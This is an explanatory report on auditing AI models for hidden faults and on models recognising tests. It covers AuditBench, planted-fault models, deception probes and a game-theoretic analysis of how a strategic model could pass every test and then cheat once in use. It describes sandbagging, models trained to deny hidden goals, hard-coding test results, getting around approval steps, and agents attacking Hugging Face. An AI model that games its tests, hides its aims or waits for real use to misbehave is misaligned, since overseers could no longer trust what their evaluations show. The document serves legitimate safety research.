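In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the planted documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, looked at which features became active, and checked the training texts that activated them most. An ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning found the documents equally well when the researchers entered the same sentence, so the autoencoder result is weaker evidence than it seemed that the team had extracted something the model was hiding.

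Access to the model's internals did help in a later test. An auditor who searches the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette finds other recipes, but the sparse autoencoder showed that features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. The researchers then switched these features on and off and established that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate, something a search of the training data could not have shown.

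The three successful teams succeeded mostly because they had the training data. The fourth team's failure is weak evidence for white-box tools, because that team apparently had access to neither the data nor the internals. A real fault may also not be traceable to a small set of training documents. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and says the work does not establish whether reading internals helps in practice.

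A later replication makes the original sparse autoencoder look somewhat less impressive. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note that the original was trained partly on the planted documents. They planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on such documents. They still found a feature that became active when the model exploited the invented errors, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the unmodified Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who didn't know about the planted aim could reasonably have labelled it "chemistry" and not investigated further. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing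 team.

### AuditBench

One game with four teams cannot give a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times.

Researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its program.

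The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models against confessing, either mildly, by teaching them to imitate evasive answers, or more strongly, by also penalising confessions. Applying every combination to the fourteen behaviours produced 56 models. Before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of attempts and those trained on conversations in about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post on the work that the stronger form reduced both figures to 2% or less.

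The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could always chat with the model. The researchers tested 13 configurations of tools, running 16 audits per model with each. Each audit ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

The most successful tools were black-box methods that take a model out of its usual role. The auditor can write the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or give it plain text to continue without any chat format (text completion). In the assisted versions, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

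| Tools given to the auditor | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

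How the researchers had trained a model affected the auditor's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. In the latter case, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

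White-box tools helped only with the easiest group, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made no real difference with models trained on conversations with milder concealment. With stronger concealment, the auditor did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone.

White-box tools did help in individual cases. The auditor found one behaviour, scepticism towards the regulation of AI, in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with an easy version of the model. It found the behaviour in 8 with sparse-autoencoder features that pointed to AI governance, in 14 with an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and in 15 with two of the assisted black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but assisted user sampling did, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

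The black-box results may also overstate how well those tools work. Assisted text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, perhaps because those models had learned by continuing documents. Its gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger concealment training. Still, a developer could let outside evaluators prefill answers or send unformatted text without handing over any weights, and on this evidence that access would help them more than most white-box tools.

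### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the auditor and checked whether its output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits.

In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. When the auditor could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools seem to do better largely because they try many inputs without the auditor having to think of them.

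Other tools misled the auditor. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often produced false confessions, which the auditor then investigated. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Petri helped it find some behaviours but made it miss others it would usually have found.

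The auditor could also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested whether the model was copying in expected results. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. The share of models in which a tool reveals evidence is therefore only an upper limit on the share in which an audit with that tool will find the problem.

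### The case for white-box tools

FAR.AI's team argues that any method based on outputs has limits that better prompts cannot remove, though AuditBench might suggest that developers should focus on better prompts.

One of these limits is that somebody has to judge the outputs, and for a powerful system the judge may have to be another powerful system. The team trained a model that assessed dangerous answers accurately, except that it rated answers that helped with biological weapons as safe when a copy of itself had written them. It recognised its own writing without any label. A linear probe is a short formula with no aims of its own, so another system cannot persuade it to collude.

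The team also argues that some secrets may never appear in a model's outputs. A model that keeps a false story consistent across many situations probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its computations, and a probe might find it there. To illustrate the problem, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. It kept denying this under aggressive questioning until the questioner gave a password.

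This example is less conclusive than it looks, because anyone who compared the model's physics answers with its other answers could have noticed the word. The argument is stronger for a model that acts on its secret only in rare circumstances, because its outputs would give an auditor much less to notice.

FAR.AI's team acknowledges that white-box methods have weaknesses. A probe can detect only what a simple weighted sum can pick out, and it may learn the wrong feature and fail on unfamiliar inputs. It also lacks the broad world knowledge that a language model used as a monitor can draw on. FAR.AI also warns, in *The Deception Problem* (2026), that models can learn to evade a white-box lie detector, and nobody has yet shown that internal readings remain reliable when a system adapts to them.

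### Faults made to order

AuditBench provides a measured value of *d*, which nuclear inspectors have never had. Researchers call the models in such tests *planted-fault models*, or model organisms.

Under the earlier formula, if 20% of systems are faulty, a system that passes an audit with a 58% detection rate still has a 9.5% chance of being faulty. The chance is about 14% with chat alone, and about 16% at the 22.2% average detection rate for the hardest group. This kind of audit therefore lowers the risk but does not come close to removing it.

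Even these success rates overstate the auditor's reliability. The auditor had ten guesses, and all 56 models contained a planted fault, so the rates don't account for false alarms. An auditor who makes ten guesses about a sound model will presumably be wrong all ten times. The earlier formula assumes that sound systems always pass, which AuditBench did not test.

The way researchers plant a fault can also change how well a tool appears to work. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which scored 85.7% of the original model's result in ordinary conversation and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Some could no longer explain their decisions and only answered yes or no.

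The team then trained the same rules into fresh copies by a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and avoided much of the damage. They also retested a tool called the *logit lens*, which treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and shows which words they make most likely. It tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In another set of 19 models, its success correlated with the models' general knowledge at 0.76. These are small models and the correlations don't prove a cause, but a test on damaged models could easily make a good tool look useless.

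The error can also go the other way, because narrow training may leave traces in a model's activations that a real fault would not. To make planted faults more realistic, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

If a weight was 2.0 before training and 2.4 after, *q* = 0.5 gives 2.2. A *q* near 1 keeps the planted fault strong, and a lower one restores more of the original model's ordinary behaviour. The researcher looks for a value that does enough of both.

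A more basic worry is that white-box tools might work only on planted faults. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools on behaviour nobody had planted. Their program collects 30 answers to each of many requests, mostly from real users, picks out something unexpected, and edits the request to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error, so the model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

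The researchers then showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the model could also consult sparse-autoencoder features, an activation oracle, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The ordinary-language tool explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

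Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted faults to whether what the model represents looks out of place. A feature about reward models is suspicious when a model is writing a recipe. But an activation that represents the names "max" and "min" looks normal, because those names appear in the code.

The study covers ordinary mistakes and oddities more than concealed aims, which might leave clearer traces. It also did not let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. It therefore did not test the method that tied the chocolate to reward models. But anyone who relies on activation readings to explain a real model's behaviour now has good reason to ask for a second kind of evidence.

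### No confirmed case to learn from

A deception detector needs examples of deception, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has the right ones. They focus on *strategic* deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it based on what the opponent will believe, and would play differently if that expectation changed.

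It is hard to tell which of these a language model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit that happened to earn rewards. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely but would want further experiments to be sure.

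Many tests also ask the model to play a role. In one, it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing a story. A probe trained on such answers might learn to detect fiction rather than lying.

Planting a fault does not solve this problem. Researchers can train a model on documents that state a false claim, but they still have to test whether the model believes it, using the same uncertain methods as for any other model. Testing is even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

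The objection is most serious for deception probes, which depend on correct labels. It is less serious for AuditBench, because people can recognise flattery or a faked test result whatever the model's reasons for producing it. A developer can therefore measure the detection rate for a defined behaviour, but has no comparable way to measure the detection rate for deceptive intent.

Nuclear inspectors are better off in this respect. They cannot make a state cheat, but some states have, and the IAEA learned from Iraq's programme what its methods had missed. AI developers can produce any number of artificial cases, but they have no natural case they can confidently label as strategic deception, at least as of the 2025 paper.

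Smith and colleagues explain why a natural case would be hard to confirm. People usually work out what someone believes from what that person does and wants. Hunger or fear is often a good guess at an animal's motive, and an analyst can often make a reasonable guess at a government's. A language model's beliefs and wants are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only action is to produce more words.

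Agents may offer better evidence, because investigators can compare what an agent did with what it claimed. The attack on Hugging Face left detailed records that allow this comparison. But METR attributed the attack mainly to an effort to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and breaking into a company's systems for that purpose does not in itself establish an intent to deceive.

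## Testing copies that may recognise the test

An inspector who cannot interpret a system's internals can still watch what the system does. This is slow work for a nuclear inspector, because a state such as Iran cannot be copied and learns from every visit. An AI developer can run the same test on a thousand identical copies of a model, none of which remembers the others' tests. This may be the AI inspector's largest advantage, but it shrinks, sometimes to nothing, if the copies can tell a test from real use.

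### Inspecting a state that remembers

Iran's officials know which rooms inspectors have entered, where they took samples and what they asked about afterwards, and nobody can make the officials forget it. A state that plans to cheat can use this knowledge to put forbidden work where inspectors seldom look, or to stop it shortly before they arrive.

Inspectors respond by making their visits hard to predict. The standard agreement lets the IAEA make some visits unannounced, and under the Additional Protocol two hours' notice is sometimes enough. Suppose a plant needs 30 days of illicit work in a year, and its staff can hide the signs within a day. If inspectors come on the first of every month, the staff can work between visits and never be caught. If the inspectors instead pick 12 dates at random and arrive without notice, the chance that at least one visit falls on a day of illicit work is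 1 − (335/365)¹², or about 64%.

Short notice also works because evidence of nuclear work is hard to remove. Staff cannot dismantle a hall of centrifuges in two hours, and uranium dust stays on the walls after the machines have gone. This means a state can fail an inspection even when it knows one is under way. A model that recognises a test only has to answer differently, which takes no time and leaves no physical residue. Surprise therefore helps the AI inspector only if the model does not notice the inspection while it is happening.

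### What copying allows

Each conversation with a language model starts from the same weights and carries over nothing from other conversations unless the developer supplies notes or records from them. A tester can therefore send the same request a thousand times, then change one word and send it a thousand times more. The experiment that renamed "max" and "min" in a piece of code found the cause of an error this way. The IAEA cannot run a comparison like this to find out what Iran would have declared if nobody had bombed it.

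Repeating a test also exposes rare faults. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one use out of 500, a tester who tries 20 times has a 4% chance of seeing it, and one who tries 1,000 times has an 86% chance. The extra trials require more computing power but no better understanding of the model.

Copies can still learn about tests indirectly. Developers train models on much of the internet, where researchers publish and discuss tests, so a model may have learned about a test before taking it. Copies that run at the same time may also exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A developer can reduce both risks by keeping its tests private and preventing copies from communicating with each other.

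A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, even with no memory of earlier tests. All the copies have the same weights, so if one behaves well because it recognises a test, the others probably will too. A thousand clean results would then provide almost no more evidence than one.

Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Engineers designed that behaviour, but *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a case in which nobody did. Researchers were breeding digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To avoid fast replicators, they checked replication rates during certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the tests and fast everywhere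 else. They had no intentions, but selection on test results produced the same behaviour as a plan to cheat would have.

### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how much assurance a clean series of tests gives against such behaviour. In their example, a company wants to be sure that its coding assistant won't write programs with security holes. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no fault. Customers then use the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it prefers to write insecure code once it is in use.

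Most versions of the example assume that a misaligned system is strategic, meaning that it behaves as if it had chosen, from all possible ways of acting, the one that benefits it most on average. Such a system need not be conscious or have real desires, but it must be consistent and competent. Whether any present model fits this description is a separate question.

The usual argument for testing does not account for strategic behaviour. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, regardless of whether it is being tested. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the odds that the assistant is misaligned were even beforehand, a clean run lowers them to less than 1 in 20,000. A misaligned assistant that did pass would write insecure code about 100 times in 10,000 uses. This reasoning works fairly well for ordinary bugs, because they occur whether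 or not anyone is testing for them.

Now suppose the assistant is strategic and recognises every test. It writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards. A sound assistant would have produced the same record, so the record is no evidence about the assistant's aims, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%. The tests still show that the assistant can write secure code, but they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because the assistant may be *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below its ability in a test).

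Things look much better for the company if the assistant can never tell a test from real use. It must then cheat at the same rate *p* in both. If it gains nothing from honest work, it wants to maximise

chance of passing × faults after release = (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

Raising *p* brings more faults after release but makes release less likely. The best value for the assistant is *p* = 1/1,001, or about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and commits about 10 faults if it does. The tests therefore catch it in most cases and keep its rate of cheating low in the rest.

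The same formula gives further results that Kovařík and colleagues do not state. A clean run lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. Against this kind of opponent, extra tests reduce the harm without making detection more likely. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant's best rate would drop to about 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of faults would drop from 10 to 1, but its chance of passing would still be 37%.

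The result also depends on the assistant's preferences. If it valued each honest use even a thousandth as much as a fault, its best policy would be never to cheat, because a long period of honest use would be worth more to it than a few faults and a large risk of losing everything. An assistant that disliked honest work would cheat far more often, and the tests would almost certainly catch it.

### When real use gives itself away

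Even if an evaluator makes every test look like real use, a system may still recognise some real use because it would be too hard to fake. For example, a large company's software might contain millions of lines of code with years of consistent history. Kovařík and colleagues describe this possibility and explain why a system might wait for such a moment. The threshold and fault counts below are derived from their set-up but do not appear in their paper.

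Let *Q* be the share of real uses that the assistant recognises with certainty as real. It never recognises a test. Whenever it is certain that a use is real, it cheats, because the company has already released it. In all other cases it behaves honestly with probability π. The quantity it wants to maximise is proportional to

π¹⁰⁰⁰ × [1 − (1 − *Q*)π]

The first factor is the chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The bracket is the share of real uses in which it cheats. Setting the derivative to zero gives

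π = 1,000 / (1,001 × (1 − *Q*))

This reaches 1 when *Q* is 1/1,001. Above that point, the assistant does best by cheating only when it is sure the use is real. If it recognises 1% of real uses, it passes every test and then commits about 100 faults, ten times as many as an assistant that recognises none and still passes.

The company cannot solve this by running more tests, because the assistant already passes all of them and would have more reason to wait. Running fewer tests might lead it to take some risks during testing, but it could always still wait, so the expected number of faults would never fall below 100.

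Recognisable tests do less damage than recognisable real use. Suppose the assistant recognises 99% of tests but can never be sure that a use is real. About ten of the 1,000 tests then still look to it like possible real use. Its best policy is to cheat in roughly a tenth of the cases it cannot identify, which again gives it a 37% chance of passing, but an assistant that passes now commits about 1,000 faults instead of 10. A handful of convincing tests can therefore keep most of the power to detect a cheat, but that power disappears if the assistant can be sure that even a small share of uses are real. Evaluators who want to improve their tests might do well to look for what occurs only in real use.

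All these cases assume that the company notices a fault when it occurs. Kovařík and colleagues also let the assistant *pretend*, for instance by leaving a security hole so subtle that a reviewer overlooks it or takes it for an honest mistake. A misaligned assistant then never has to do fully honest work, even in tests. By the same arithmetic, if a hidden fault is worth at least a thousandth as much to the assistant as an open one, the assistant will never commit an open one. It will pass every test and can leave a hidden fault in each of the 10,000 uses.

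The table compares the cases. An asterisk marks a derived figure.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a clean run | Faults if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% fault rate, no strategy | 0.004%* | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50%* | Up to 10,000* |
| Recognises neither tests nor real use | 37% | 27%* | 10 |
| Recognises 99% of tests, no real use | 37%* | 27%* | About 1,000* |
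| Recognises 1% of real uses, no tests | 100%* | 50%* | 100* |
| Can commit faults that the company cannot see | 100%* | 50%* | 10,000 hidden* |

Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a simple model as results about reality. A real system might be bad at strategy, or its aims might change from one conversation to the next. It would also need unusual self-control to cheat only once in a thousand tasks, because its copies cannot agree on which of them should cheat, so each would have to cheat at random with a very low probability.

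Anthropic tried to measure a similar skill, the ability to take a harmful action so rarely that tests before release would miss it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the test clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the company had little confidence in the result and no other test of the skill ready. So it is unclear how well a model of that generation could follow the policy in the third row, but waiting for an unmistakable sign of real use probably takes less skill than cheating at an exact rate.

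### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models records of conversations and asking where they came from. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary chats, and others were longer tasks in which a model used software tools.

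After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was probably part of a test suite. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers assembled 20 questions, four from an earlier study. They used a fifth of the records to choose the best combination for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another.

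The results are AUROC scores, which measure how well a judge tells tests from real conversations. The score is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.0.

The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89. Part of Anthropic's rise may come from size, because the comparison is between a small model and a large one. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All three companies have since released stronger models, which would recognise tests more reliably if the trend continued.

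Li and colleagues found that all the judges tended to take conversations written by Claude models for real use. Which model had written a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores on real conversations, when ideally it would account for none. A judge could therefore look better or worse at spotting tests depending on which models' conversations the researchers had collected. This problem also affects earlier measurements. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction, but the figures for the twelve models do not include it.

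A model that can classify a finished record when asked may never consider, while working, whether it is being tested. If it answers honestly, its score is therefore probably an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Li and colleagues did not test whether models gave wrong answers to hide their ability. A model that did so could notice more unprompted than its score suggests.

AUROC also averages over all pairs of records, whereas the outcome of the game depends on the few records a model can be certain about. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 might be certain about the most distinctive 1% of real uses, which would be enough for the waiting policy, while one with 0.89 might guess well on most records without being certain about any. An evaluator worried about strategic behaviour would need to know how often a model is right when it is certain that a use is real.

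The UK's AI Security Institute measured recognition in a more specific setting, with tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Over three working days it compared an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 with two older models. Anthropic published the results in the system card:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned unprompted that it was in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
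| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model was the best at recognising the tests and by far the least likely to mention it. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

A recognition rate of 45.5% would not by itself make a large test series useless. Suppose Opus 4.6 had a fixed 1% fault rate and suppressed the fault whenever it recognised a test. In a series of 1,000 tests, about 545 would go unrecognised, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once would still be 99.6%. This calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random. In practice, it might recognise the tests that matter most, because they involve the strangest situations.

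### Recognition without a word

Models often recognise a test internally without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal and stated recognition in six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a user or to an evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, which they used as a probe on other prompts.

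In every model, the probe separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer. That is a fairly weak requirement, since the researchers could pick the best of many layers, and the probe did worse than chance on some of them. The test questions and users' messages also differed in topic and length, but the researchers think it unlikely that the probe was responding mainly to such features, because it was built from closely matched pairs.

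They then collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 look for any sign that the model knew it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's reading and GPT-5.4's score was below 0.19 in every model and layer. For four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction did at least as well as the probe. The internal signal therefore barely predicted when a model would mention the test, and the lack of any mention did not mean that the signal was absent.

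Changing a model's activations can still change how often it mentions tests. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" side, three of them mentioned tests more often, scoring 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth responded irregularly and often produced empty answers. The researchers caution that these results do not establish that the models behave strategically.

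Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to selected partners in June, compares three ways of measuring the model's awareness that it is being tested. One uses probes, another translates activations into ordinary language, and the third asks the model at the end of a conversation how likely it was that the conversation was a test. All three detected high rates of awareness in the company's automated audits, but they agreed only weakly on *which* conversations the model suspected were tests. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be unreliable. A developer who relied on any one of them could easily overestimate how convincing a test was.

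Some test scenarios are inherently suspicious. In one of Anthropic's, the model finds a file in which an earlier copy of itself explains how to undermine the security of its surroundings. Anthropic had another model rate each scenario for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and all the measures of awareness of being tested rose with the rating. Making the details more realistic may not help much when the events themselves are suspicious. But a model that found such a file in real use might also suspect a test, and then its behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. Anthropic cannot tell whether a model would suspect a test there, because it has no reliable supply of comparable situations from real use.

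Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model showed awareness of being tested. Apollo's preliminary tests had found no extreme misbehaviour, but its summary with Anthropic states that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK institute tested a version of the same model and reported findings, but warned that awareness complicated them. The model mentioned testing often in Apollo's tests but in only 2.3% of the institute's conversations, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the tests.

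### Suppressing the signal

A developer with white-box access can try to make a model forget that it is in a test. It records the activations for a prompt that describes a test and for a similar prompt that describes real use, and subtracts one from the other. The difference, *v*, is a rough direction for "this is a test". During the actual test, the developer subtracts some of it at every layer:

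new activation = old activation − *s* × *v*

The number *s* sets the strength. If misbehaviour increases, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. The IAEA has no comparable way to make a government unaware that inspectors are present.

Any change to a model's activations can alter its behaviour, so the experiment needs controls. Anthropic uses directions taken from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves. If the train direction has as much effect as the test direction, the change in behaviour probably has little to do with tests.

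The company had already tried suppression in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that it reduced the model's remarks about tests and sometimes increased misaligned answers. The 2026 experiments are more detailed.

In its automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed four directions. Suppressing one of them, based on the contrast between a test and an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without suppression, but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suppressed model was mainly more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

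In separate tests that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, this more serious misbehaviour stayed near zero under every kind of suppression. Anthropic also looked for sandbagging on two sets of biology questions. Suppression did not significantly change the model's scores, so there was no sign that it had been hiding knowledge.

These results are less reassuring because the suppression only partly worked. On the blackmail test, it almost eliminated the model's remarks about being in a test. It also substantially reduced the unspoken awareness that Anthropic detected with an activation oracle, but the rate remained fairly high. The model may have avoided blackmail because it would never do it, or because it still partly recognised the test.

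Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, showed a similar pattern. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of its system card, the strongest suppression brought its average score for misaligned behaviour to about 2.6, still below the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without suppression. Cooperation with misuse increased, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little.

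For Mythos 5, Anthropic used 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because they tended to make the model talk about tests. It applied suppression at a tenth of the strength used on Opus 4.6. Suppressing one direction, based on descriptions of an AI that behaves differently when nobody is watching, clearly reduced talk about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. The model more readily accepted claims of authority it could not check and got around steps that required approval. Its unprompted deception also rose somewhat, but attempts to preserve itself or gain power stayed rare.

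Anthropic reports that the controls shifted misaligned behaviour by amounts comparable to or smaller than this direction did, so part of the increase might come simply from disturbing the model. The direction with the strongest effect on Opus 4.6 raises a similar doubt. Other researchers found that suppressing it may make a model more conversational and friendly, and Anthropic's own experiments agree. A friendlier model might help with harmful requests more often for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

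In the conversations that suppression changed most, Mythos 5 often still noted a problem in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one. If so, a test could correctly show what the model understands but overstate how carefully it behaves in real use.

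### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's ability to recognise tests does not show that it behaves differently in them, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. Heidari and colleagues do not claim that it does, and Li and colleagues set aside the question of whether behaviour changes, which they consider harder to measure.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models behave only slightly differently in tests and in real use. It remains "fairly confident" that it can detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5, partly because earlier models behaved in real use broadly as tests had led it to expect. It also has many realistic records of its own staff using its models, which matter most for checking whether a model might tamper with its safeguards or with the training of its successor. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being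 tested also produced limited changes.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may even help it recognise misuse. A request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material looks like both a test and a crime, and a model that refuses it for either reason will also refuse it in real life. Suppressing the suspicion could then produce misbehaviour that would never occur outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences.

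Recognition does seem to have mattered in some cases. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a test where doing well in biology would supposedly prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers. It then considered that this might be a test of whether it would underperform on purpose, and gave the right answers. A tester who saw only those answers would not have known that the model had planned to sandbag.

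Recognition also had a milder effect on Mythos 5. In programming tasks during training, the model often seemed to recognise that its work was being graded. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model drew less attention to its own good conduct and said less often that it was following instructions. The suppression mainly affected presentation, not the overall content of its solutions. This suggests that a model can adjust its manner to an examiner, though it does not suggest a hidden aim.

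Outside commentators disagree about how far the tests can be trusted. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested is not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests better and mention it less. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

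The evidence suggests that recognising a test makes present models look somewhat better behaved than they are, mainly by making them less likely to go along with harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence about a strategic system. Earlier models behaved as expected in real use, but only as far as anybody noticed, and a system that waited for rare and unmistakable opportunities to misbehave would have produced the same record until one arrived.

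Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar gap. Anthropic had an AI model examine 2,440 records from such tests of Mythos 5 for signs of sandbagging or refusal, and researchers checked the nine it flagged. Anthropic found no worrying case in the final model. In two records, a version with its safety training removed reasoned that it should not try too hard at part of a dangerous task. An earlier check of 1,000 records from Opus 4.6 found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check if the model never put its intention into words.

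### An unannounced visit to an AI system

The nearest equivalent of an unannounced visit is an inspection of real use. One way to do this is to build tests from real conversations. Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its own programmers with Claude Opus 4.6 and reports finding no sabotage. For Mythos 5, audits built from real programming sessions produced less awareness of being tested than any other kind of audit. Awareness was about as low as in real sessions according to the probes, but markedly higher on the other two measures.

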